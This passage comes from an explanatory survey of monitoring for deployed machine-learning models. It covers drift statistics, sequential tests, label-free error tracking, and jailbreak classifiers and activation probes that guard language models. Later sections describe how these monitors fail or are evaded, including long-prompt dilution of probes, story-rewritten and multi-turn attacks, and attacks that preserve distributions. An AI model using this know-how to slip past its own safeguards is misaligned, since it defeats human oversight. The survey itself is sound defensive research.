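| Under 30 | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.069 |
| 30–44 | 30% | 25% | 15 points | 0.009 |
| 45–59 | 30% | 35% | 10 points | 0.008 |
| 60 and over | 20% | 30% | 0 points | 0.041 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

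D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of values up to x, and the maximum is taken over all x. Half of the reference customers are under 45, compared with 35 percent of this week's customers. This is the largest gap between the two distributions, so D is 0.15.

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, adds up the differences over all the groups. If pⱼ is the new share of group j and qⱼ its reference share, then

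PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The contributions in the table add up to a PSI of 0.127, and more than half of that comes from the missing customers under 30. By the rule of thumb in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The shop's PSI is between the two, which means a small change. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper limit at 0.2 instead.

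These limits don't take sample size into account. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) describes a better approach, based on a 2021 result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. If n reference inputs and m new ones are sorted into r groups and nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m) follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 customers in each sample, the shop's PSI is significant at the 5 percent level only if it exceeds 0.156, so 0.127 could be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the limit is 0.016 and the change is almost certainly real. If the shop used ten age groups and samples of 100, its PSI would average 0.18 with no change at all, and a monitor with a limit of 0.1 would raise a false alarm on about five batches in six.

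The PSI also becomes infinite if a group appears in only one of the samples, so a single customer from a new country could set off the alarm.

Checking features one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of the shop's visitors use phones and half use computers, and half come by day and half in the evening. In the reference data, all the phone users come in the evening, but now they all come by day. Neither feature's distribution has changed, so both KS and PSI are zero.

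Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it compares whole inputs. It uses a similarity function k, often exp(−distance²/2):

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between them

If each feature is 0 or 1, two identical visits have a similarity of 1, visits that differ in one feature have a similarity of 0.61, and visits that differ in both have a similarity of 0.37. The average similarity is 0.68 within each batch and 0.61 between them, so MMD² is about 0.15, whereas two identical distributions would give zero. To set a threshold, engineers can shuffle the inputs between the two batches many times and see how large MMD² becomes by chance.

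Pullu and colleagues tested such methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online shop Trendyol, into which they inserted artificial changes. With strong changes, a fast approximation of MMD had a detection rate of 80.4 percent and a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent. The KS method raised an alarm every time, with or without a change, because it used the largest gap in any column, and columns resembling ID numbers always had a large gap. When the changes affected only 0.29 to 0.57 percent of the rows, MMD was unreliable too.

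### Testing many features

A 5 percent false alarm rate is for one test. If a monitor tests 50 independent features, the probability of at least one false alarm in a batch is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The average is 2.5 false alarms per batch. Real features are usually correlated, which changes the exact figure but does not solve the problem.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent among the tests. Each feature then raises an alarm only at the 0.1 percent level, and the probability of any false alarm stays below 5 percent even if the features are correlated. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With samples of 100, the KS statistic for one feature has to reach about 0.28 instead of 0.19 to raise an alarm.

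*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring* proposes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. For each feature, the monitor calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. It ranks the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.001, and flags its feature and all those ranked before it. If the features are independent, on average at most 5 percent of the flagged features are false alarms. This procedure works well for a dashboard that an engineer looks through, but Bonferroni is a better fit for an alarm that stops the system.

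### Testing again and again

Repeating a test over time also raises the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that runs one test a week at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. If engineers add each week's data to one growing sample and test it again, a false alarm becomes certain in the long run. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that a standard confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, not for one that depends on when somebody decides to stop.

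A team could apply the Bonferroni correction to the 52 tests, but it would have to fix the number of tests in advance, without knowing how much data it will need to detect a given shift. Sequential tests avoid this problem by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the monitor checks. One common tool is a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that are all correct at once with, say, 95 percent probability. Each interval is wider than a standard one, so detection takes longer.

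A sequential test of the inputs would still raise an alarm over a harmless change, as with the chest X-rays during the pandemic. In 2022, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas therefore proposed applying confidence sequences to the model's errors instead.

### Betting that the model is failing

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, also monitor errors but use a method called testing by betting. The team first sets a limit r on the model's expected loss, where the loss z for each decision is between 0 and 1. For a classifier, z can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the loss will exceed r. Once the label for decision t arrives, the stake becomes

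Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ · (zₜ − r))

The size of the bet, λₜ, may depend only on earlier losses. If the expected loss never exceeds r, no betting strategy can make a profit on average. The probability of the stake ever reaching 1/α is then at most α (Ville's inequality), so the monitor raises an alarm at that level.

For example, suppose r and α are both 10 percent, so that the alarm comes when the stake reaches 10. With λ = 2, each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 2.8 and each right one by 0.8. At an error rate of 10 percent, the average multiplier is exactly 1. At 30 percent, the stake typically reaches 10 after about 15 decisions. But if the error rate is only 15 percent, a λ of 2 is too large and the stake tends to shrink. The best λ is then about 0.56, and the stake takes around 190 decisions to reach 10. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust λ to the average and variability of past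 losses.

The researchers compared this monitor with a simpler one that raises an alarm as soon as the average loss exceeds the limit. In one test, photographs of house numbers gradually replaced the ordinary photographs that a classifier was trained on. The other tests used satellite images from later years and readings from a ship's engine as it wore out. In each test, they monitored many settings of the system's decision threshold, with r and α at 10 percent. The table shows the results when both monitors used the last 50 observations.

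| Test | Average delay, simple monitor | Average delay, betting | Settings with over 10% false alarms, simple monitor | Same, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 77 steps | 349 steps | 71% | 0% |
| Satellite images | 101 steps | 239 steps | 6% | 0% |
| Ship's engine | 146 steps | 394 steps | 9% | 0% |

The betting monitor's guarantee held in every test, but the monitor took two to five times as long to raise an alarm. Using ten labelled inputs per step instead of one cut the delay on house numbers to 176 steps, but required about five times as many labels in total.

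The method assumes nothing about the kind of shift, but it needs a bounded loss and a label after every decision. If diagnoses take three months to arrive, the alarm will be at least three months late. The guarantee also applies to each threshold setting separately, so it does not cover a team that keeps switching to whichever setting looks best.

### Tracking errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model, trained on labelled data to estimate the primary model's error on each input. These estimates are often poor, so the method does not rely on their exact size. It uses additional labelled data to choose two cutoffs, one above which a true error counts as large and one above which it flags an input based on the estimated error. It then tracks the share of flagged inputs.

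Suppose that 20 percent of the labelled inputs have large errors, and the estimates flag 18 percent of the inputs, 15 correctly and 3 wrongly. In use, the flagged share rises to 30 percent. If wrong flags still make up at most 3 percent of the inputs, at least 27 percent now have large errors. The monitor raises an alarm if this is clearly higher than the 15 percent correctly flagged before, after allowing for uncertainty in both numbers. A confidence sequence limits the total probability of a false alarm.

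This guarantee assumes that wrong flags do not become more common. When Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption against the true labels, it held in only about half of the cases. In the others, the share of wrong flags usually rose by less than one percentage point, which would rarely cause a false alarm. But a team without labels cannot check which case applies.

The researchers created more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets by removing certain groups from the training data and reintroducing them later. Their method detected 83 percent of the harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Tracking the average estimated error detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. The comparison is not exact because a shift counted as harmful if the method being tested would have raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the set of harmful shifts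 could differ between the two methods.

The results on natural shifts were more modest. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on 2014 census data from single US states to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested them on other states and years. The alarms came on average about 430 inputs after the shift and only 1.9 percent were false, but the monitor missed 52 percent of the harmful shifts.

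They also compared their method with the Detectron, which trains new models to contradict the primary one. On health survey data with 8,593 new inputs, the Detectron detected 98 percent of the harmful shifts and their method detected 74 percent, but 60 percent of the Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4 percent for their method. The Detectron raised an alarm on 1,126 of 1,700 batches that contained no shift. Its calibration should have kept alarms to about 5 percent of those batches, so something in the setup probably made it perform worse than it should.

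No method of this kind can detect pure concept drift, because the estimated errors depend only on the inputs.

In 2025, Schirmer and colleagues extended label-free monitoring to models that keep adapting during use, according to *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes another 2025 method, by Prinster and colleagues, that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm about harmful ones.

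### Using a few labels, or old ones

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the assumptions behind label-free methods are hard to verify, and uses a small number of true labels instead. A second model labels a large set of inputs, and experts label a small random sample. Suppose the primary model is wrong on 6 percent of the large set by the second model's labels. On the small sample, it is wrong on 9 percent by the experts' labels but 5 percent by the second model's. The second model's labels therefore understate the error by about 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 10 percent.

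Bad labels from the second model make this estimate less precise but do not bias it, so the limit on false alarms holds even if that model is very inaccurate. The method still needs some expert labels in every round.

Both this method and the one by Amoukou and colleagues track the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a recent problem. If a model has an error rate of 5 percent for 10,000 decisions and then 15 percent, the average takes another 10,000 decisions to reach 10 percent. Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead.

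Old labels can also help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an observed shift on data with known labels and measures how the model performs there. This requires knowing what caused the shift. If the average age in the shop's records falls, the shop may have younger customers, or a software fault may be recording missing ages as zero. Engineers can reproduce a change in customers by giving young customers more weight in the old data, and the fault by replacing some of the ages with zeros. The effects on accuracy may be very different, and only the fault needs repair. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of current performance and of the benefit of a repair.

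Another option is to require two warning signs. *When to Trust a PFN*, the work on foundation models for tabular data, proposes raising an alarm only if its test detects a shift and the model's confidence has also dropped. The extra condition may prevent some false alarms and cannot add any. In tests on two harmful shifts, the combined test still raised an alarm every time. However, it would miss a shift that makes the model wrong without lowering its confidence.

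### Metrics built for one application

Standard metrics treat all changes alike. If a team knows which changes are harmless in its application, a metric designed to ignore them can do better.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor for detecting harmful change in models that estimate the probability that a borrower will default. In a recession, defaults rise everywhere, so a monitor that tracks the default rate raises an alarm even if the model still separates risky loans from safe ones. The paper's monitor takes the number of defaults in each month as given and examines only which loans defaulted.

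Suppose the model gives two loans default probabilities of 2 and 10 percent. If exactly one of them defaults, the probability that it is the riskier one should be about 84 percent. A recession that doubles the odds of default for both loans doesn't change this probability. But if the model exaggerates the difference between the loans, the probability is lower, for example 70 percent if the true difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) is half as large as predicted. The monitor combines this evidence from month to month in a sequential test, so the lender can check it at any time.

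Because the monitor ignores the overall level, the lender may lose a lot of money without an alarm if the model underestimates the odds of default by half for every loan. The lender therefore needs a separate check on the level. The monitor also can't detect a change until the lender knows which loans defaulted.

Engineers should also check that a purpose-built metric tracks model performance. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes MMC+, a drift metric for medical images whose alarm threshold of 10 was set before any drift occurred. When the metric exceeded 10, the model's AUROC was much less likely to stay within three standard deviations of its reference average. An MMC+ alarm is therefore more useful than a PSI above 0.25, which has no fixed relation to performance.

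### Attacks that barely change the distribution

Batch statistics are poor at detecting a small number of attacks. If an attacker alters a share p of a batch, no cumulative share can change by more than p, so the KS statistic can't rise by more than p, however strange the altered inputs are. In a service with a million inputs a day, 100 attacks can raise it by at most 0.0001. With a reference sample of the same size, the threshold at the 5 percent level is about 0.0019, so an attacker could alter well over a thousand inputs a day without triggering an alarm. MMD has a similar limit, since altered inputs contribute only in proportion to their share. Monitoring errors doesn't help much, because 100 extra mistakes raise the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Grouping inputs by user can help if the attacks come from a few accounts, because the attacks then make up a larger share of those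 accounts' batches.

The usual checks may show no change even when every input has been altered. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Shapes are not enough* for particle physics, where researchers train classifiers on simulated collisions and use them on real ones. To check the simulation, physicists usually compare the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features in simulated and real data. Bechtle and colleagues designed an attack, CONSERVAttack, that changes a classifier's predictions while keeping these distributions and correlations nearly the same. They were more worried about simulation errors that these checks would miss than about attackers.

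In one task, a network used 30 features to separate collisions that produce a Higgs boson from other collisions. Over ten runs, the attack changed 89 percent of the predictions on average. In all but one run, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ, averaged less than 0.02 across the features. A distance of 0.02 corresponds to a PSI of about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1. In a second task with 87 features, the attack changed 67.5 percent of the predictions, and the average distance was 0.045.

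The changes were small but may have been detectable. Bechtle and colleagues judged them largely by looking at plots, because these measures have no agreed threshold. With ten groups and roughly 10,000 collisions in each sample, a chi-square test would detect a change with a PSI of 0.003 about 80 percent of the time. A physicist with enough data might therefore notice a change that a monitor using the usual PSI limits would miss.

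The researchers then trained another network to distinguish altered collisions from unaltered ones. They tested it on attacks made against other copies of the classifier, trained from different random starting points. In the Higgs task, such attacks had changed roughly 70 percent of the predictions. After the detector removed the collisions it flagged as altered, 5 to 8 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Training the classifier on altered collisions reduced the success rate less, to between 15 and 20 percent. When the researchers made the attack also preserve nonlinear relations between features, it succeeded less often, and the detector worked about as well as before. The detector evidently used more complex patterns than the standard checks measure.

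Its false alarm rate is a bigger concern. In the second task, at strict settings, the detector rejected about 20 percent of unaltered collisions. The rate was almost the same for real collisions, even though the detector had trained only on simulated ones. Some unaltered collisions set off alarms in several of the ten runs, more often than chance would explain.

The tests used the same kind of attack as the training, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, so its detection rate could be much lower against a new kind of attack or an attacker who knows about the detector. The detector also needed many examples. When Bechtle and colleagues trained it on only 2,500 altered collisions, it missed a larger share of the attacks.

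## Learned monitors: models trained to recognise failure

The detector that Bechtle and colleagues trained on altered particle collisions is a learned monitor, because its decision rule came from examples. Most of the monitors described so far also use data, but only to set the limits of a rule that engineers wrote, such as the sides of a box. With a learned monitor, training also determines which features matter and how to combine them.

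A learned monitor predicts whether the primary model will fail, whereas an auxiliary model predicts the answer to the task. Given a photograph of a stop sign, an auxiliary model might output "stop sign", while a learned monitor might output "18 percent chance that the classifier is wrong". The monitor can be much smaller than a model that recognises every kind of sign, but engineers usually need examples of failure to train it.

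### Predicting errors and accuracy

To build an error predictor, engineers run the primary model on labelled inputs and record the score it gives each class and whether its answer is right. They then train a small network to predict from the scores whether an answer is right. This network can use all the scores, whereas a confidence threshold uses only the highest. Zhihui Shao, Jianyi Yang and Shaolei Ren proposed a monitor of this kind in 2020.

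*Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) presents a simpler version that groups inputs by the model's confidence and records the share of correct answers in each group. That share is the probability that the model's answer to an input in the group is correct, and the average of these probabilities over a batch estimates accuracy. Here is an invented example.

| Model's confidence | Right answers in the labelled data | Inputs in the new batch |
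|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 97% | 700 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 85% | 200 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 70% | 100 |

The estimated accuracy for this batch is 91.9 percent. If the new photographs show fog and the model is right on only 80 percent of those in the top group, the true accuracy is 80 percent, but the estimate is still 91.9 percent.

One remedy is to include such conditions in the training data. Also in 2020, Sebastian Schelter and colleagues trained models to predict accuracy using deliberately corrupted data. Engineers make many copies of a labelled dataset and damage each one in a different way or to a different degree. For each copy, they summarise the primary model's scores and calculate its true accuracy. A second model, the monitor, then learns to estimate accuracy from the summary. If the primary model was about 80 percent accurate on copies where its average confidence was 0.85, the monitor will give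 a similar estimate for a new batch with that average.

Recent work confirms that tests with synthetic disturbances help predict how accurate image models will be on disturbed images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that predictions based only on performance on clean images were off by an average of 4.87 percentage points for one data source and 6.62 for another. Adding measurements from synthetic disturbances reduced these errors to 2.69 and 3.03 points, which is accurate enough to notice a ten-point drop in accuracy but not a two-point one. The extra measurements did not reliably improve predictions of how many errors a system would accept or how many correct answers it would start to reject.

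### Recognising altered inputs

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. If it was trained only on ordinary images, the rebuilt image tends to lose an attacker's small alterations. A monitor can therefore run the classifier on both versions and raise an alarm if the results differ. For example, the classifier may read an altered sign as a speed limit of 80 but the rebuilt image as a limit of 30. In 2020, Janis Klaise and colleagues described using autoencoders to flag adversarial inputs in deployed systems. This approach needs no examples of attacks, but rebuilding can also remove details that the classifier needs, which causes false alarms.

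A more direct approach is to attack the primary model, collect the altered inputs, and train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary ones.

| Monitor | Training data | Input in use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error predictor | The model's scores on labelled inputs, marked right or wrong | Scores for one input | Probability that the answer is wrong |
| Accuracy predictor | Damaged copies of a labelled dataset | Summary of the scores for a batch | Estimated accuracy |
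| Autoencoder | Ordinary inputs | One input | Rebuilt input, to compare with the original |
| Attack classifier | Ordinary inputs and known attacks | One input or its activations | Probability of an attack |

### The case for learning the rule

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes two obstacles to writing rules by hand. The system lacks a precise specification, and its inputs have so many dimensions that nobody can check every condition it may meet. Even a tiny photograph contains 3,072 numbers, and no one could write useful thresholds for them. But a team can collect its model's past mistakes, or produce new ones by damaging inputs and attacking the model, and train a monitor on them.

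Another advantage of training an error predictor on failures is that it learns to detect wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs. Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions, because unusual inputs are often not the ones a model gets wrong.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests individual neurons in language models as detectors of harmful text. Shone and Dunlap selected the neurons without any training, based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

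Learned monitors are harder to check than traditional safety monitors, which, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, are simple so that engineers can rely on them. A learned monitor can itself fail on new kinds of input, on the same inputs as the primary model, or when someone tries to fool it. The best evidence on these risks comes from language models, which several companies now protect with learned monitors.

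### Classifiers that guard language models

Developers train language models to refuse to help with dangerous tasks, such as building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to help anyway. Monitors for jailbreaks check for harmful answers rather than wrong ones, and usually check for harmful requests as well.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents a system from the AI company Anthropic in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer. Both are language models trained on examples that other models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system blocked kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the amount of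 computation by 23.7 percent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors. The first uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together because each can look harmless on its own. The second adds a classifier that uses less compute to screen all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. The third replaces the screening classifier with a probe, a tiny classifier that uses the protected model's activations.

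The researchers asked testers to develop jailbreaks for eight dangerous questions. They counted a single jailbreak as a serious vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
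| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last drop in compute comes from replacing the first classifier with a probe. If the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 3, passing 10 percent of exchanges to the second brings the average to 1.3 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent, so the average falls to 0.165 units, about an eighth as much.

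The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the oldest system, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. No attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions in roughly 1,700 hours of testing, which is more reassuring.

At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, the service in the earlier example, with a million inputs a day, would refuse 500 of them instead of raising about 10,000 alarms. The refusal rate does not measure how many harmful queries got through. Cunningham and colleagues tested that separately on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak testers. Their best probe, used alone, reduced the attack success rate to about 1.4 percent.

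### Probes on the model's own activations

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard way to build a probe. Engineers run the language model on labelled texts, record the activations in one layer, and fit a logistic regression:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations for the current token (a word or part of one), w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For a language model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 calculations per token for a probe on every layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion calculations per token. Anthropic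 reported in 2025 that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that was 2 percent of the size of the protected model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer.

Training a probe to raise alarms during a conversation is difficult when the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to tokens that the probe already rates as harmful, so a harmless opening has little effect. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and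 the two together worked best.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) label parts of conversations instead. Their Iris Cyber Probe guards Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, against use in cyberattacks. At each token, the probe compresses 5,120 activations into 64 features and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, so its score also reflects earlier messages. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. The training data consisted of 52,387 conversations, divided into about a million parts. Another language model labelled each part as harmful or harmless by working through a series of questions about the company's policy.

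In one comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe with either a label for each part of a conversation or one label for the whole conversation. Labelling each part raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained with whole-conversation labels was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm.

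The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, it detected 93.1 percent of the harmful parts, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. This comparison favours the probe, because it had learned from the same kind of labels used to score the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. For whole conversations, the probe detected 94.1 percent and Kimi K3 92.6 percent, so the probe's main advantage was in finding where the harm occurred.

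A stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1 percent of harmless conversations, reduced the probe's detection rate to 65 percent of harmful parts and 80.2 percent of harmful conversations. Even at the 5 percent setting, the probe raised its first alarm after the first harmful part in 28 percent of harmful conversations and raised no alarm in 6 percent.

The probe also slows the service. When it shared the four graphics processors that ran Beam, output fell by 4.8 percent with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor limited the loss of output to 0.6 percent but required 25 percent more processors.

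### Failures unlike the training examples

A learned monitor can do very well on the failures it trained on and miss a new kind completely. Suppose engineers train an error predictor for a road-sign classifier on blurred and noisy photographs, and it learns this rule:

probability of error = σ(6 · blur + 5 · noise + k · covered − 4)

Blur and noise range from 0 to 1, and "covered" is the share of the sign that is hidden. None of the training photographs had a covered sign, so "covered" was always 0 and any value of k fits the data equally well. Standard training methods tend to produce small weights, so they leave k at 0.

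| Photograph | Blur | Noise | Covered | Predicted probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 5% |
| Blurred | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 79% |
| Noisy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 75% |
| Half covered by snow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |

The photograph of the snowy sign is sharp, so the monitor treats it like a clear one, even if the classifier misreads most such signs. Testing the monitor on new blurred and noisy photographs would not reveal the problem.

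Google DeepMind met the same problem in practice when it trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

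| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Averaging explains the first result. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 100 harmless ones score −1, the average is 4.5. Add 900,000 more harmless tokens, and the average falls to about −1. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a huge number of harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh the harmful request.

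Using only the highest scores avoids this, but the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some harmless token scores highly by chance. Taking the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens was a good compromise. Training on long prompts worked at least as well but took 22 times as much compute.

Both solutions required knowing in advance that long prompts would be a problem. The probe with the ten-token average still missed 42 percent of the attacks that another language model had rewritten as part of a story. It also missed 26 percent of the attacks that developed over several messages, even though its training data included such attacks.

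New conditions can change the false alarm rate as well. With its threshold fixed at the 5 percent setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. It flagged about 19 percent of the harmless conversations in a small collection from a security company, with a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. On single requests, it detected 78.7 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7 percent of the harmless ones.

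A team can estimate this risk by leaving a whole category of failure out of the training data and testing the monitor on it. For the road-sign monitor, that would mean training on blur alone and testing on noise. A poor result would show that the monitor recognises particular kinds of damage rather than errors in general. A good result would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the monitor works in untested conditions such as snow.

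### Errors that the monitor and the model share

A monitor that reads the primary model's scores or activations can use only the information they contain. If a horse in a pasture produces the same activations as a cow, training cannot teach this monitor to tell them apart. A monitor that receives the photograph could learn the difference, but it would need a larger network and examples of the primary model's mistake.

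This dependence may matter less when the failure is a harmful answer. To answer a disguised request usefully, a language model has to work out what the request means, so its activations probably contain the meaning that the disguise hides from a separate classifier. This would explain why probes and text classifiers seem to complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did on which jailbreak attempts looked most harmful. A weighted average of the probe's and the text classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data, which usually inflates a result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

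Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the probe's result in clear cases and passing uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to detect attacks. Their measure of error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, the combination did better than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. They also state that one probe alone outperformed all the language models, but in their main results that probe has an error of 2.50 percent, compared with 2.04 for Flash.

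When monitors run in sequence, the second classifier can correct the probe's false alarms, but it cannot catch attacks that the probe confidently rates as harmless, because it never receives them. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to pass on nearly all attacks, even if most of the inputs it passes on are harmless. Running both monitors on every input would avoid this problem but lose most of the reduction in compute.

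### Attackers who target the monitor

Ferreira and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, and recommend dedicated ones. But a dedicated monitor that learns from examples can itself be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Determined testers have found at least one way to evade each of the recent systems described here.

Defenders can reply that the attacker has to fool two models at once, as with an auxiliary model, and that evading the monitor can make the answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks that had defeated the earlier classifiers to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of the questions correctly without the attacks, 32.3 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a method that reduces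 accuracy less.

How much protection a monitor provides depends on whether the attacker can adapt to it. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had found against Beam. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. Without the probe, the attacker had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful tasks. With the probe, 16 of those 77 tasks still had a successful attack that raised no alarm. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so these figures do not show how well the probe would resist an attack designed to evade it. The tests by Cunningham and colleagues are more informative on this point because people attacked the whole system, including the monitor. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

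When someone finds a new attack, engineers can add examples of it to the training data without working out a rule that describes it. They then have to choose a new threshold and check that the monitor still detects the old attacks. A probe also needs retraining whenever an update changes the primary model's activations. A separate text classifier can stay in place, but the updated model may fail in ways the classifier wasn't trained to recognise.

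## How monitors compare when tested side by side

The detection rates reported so far do not show which monitor is best, because they come from different primary models, bad inputs and thresholds. In a fair comparison, every monitor watches the same primary model, since a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to find. All the monitors are tested on the same kinds of bad input in the same proportions. Engineers set each threshold in advance, using only data that a real user would have, and then count how many of the model's errors each monitor stops. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

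### What a single score hides

Most comparisons report the AUROC, which for a monitor is the probability that it gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. Another common measure is the false alarm rate at 95 percent detection, which is the share of good cases that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the bad ones. Conversely, the survey by Ferreira and colleagues lists the detection rate when the monitor accepts 95 percent of the good cases.

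These measures can disagree completely, as two hypothetical monitors show. Monitor A scores 60 percent of the bad cases above every good one but can't distinguish the rest from good cases. Monitor B gives every bad case a score typical of the highest-scoring 40 percent of good cases.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 87.5% | 38% |
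| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 60.4% | 2.5% |

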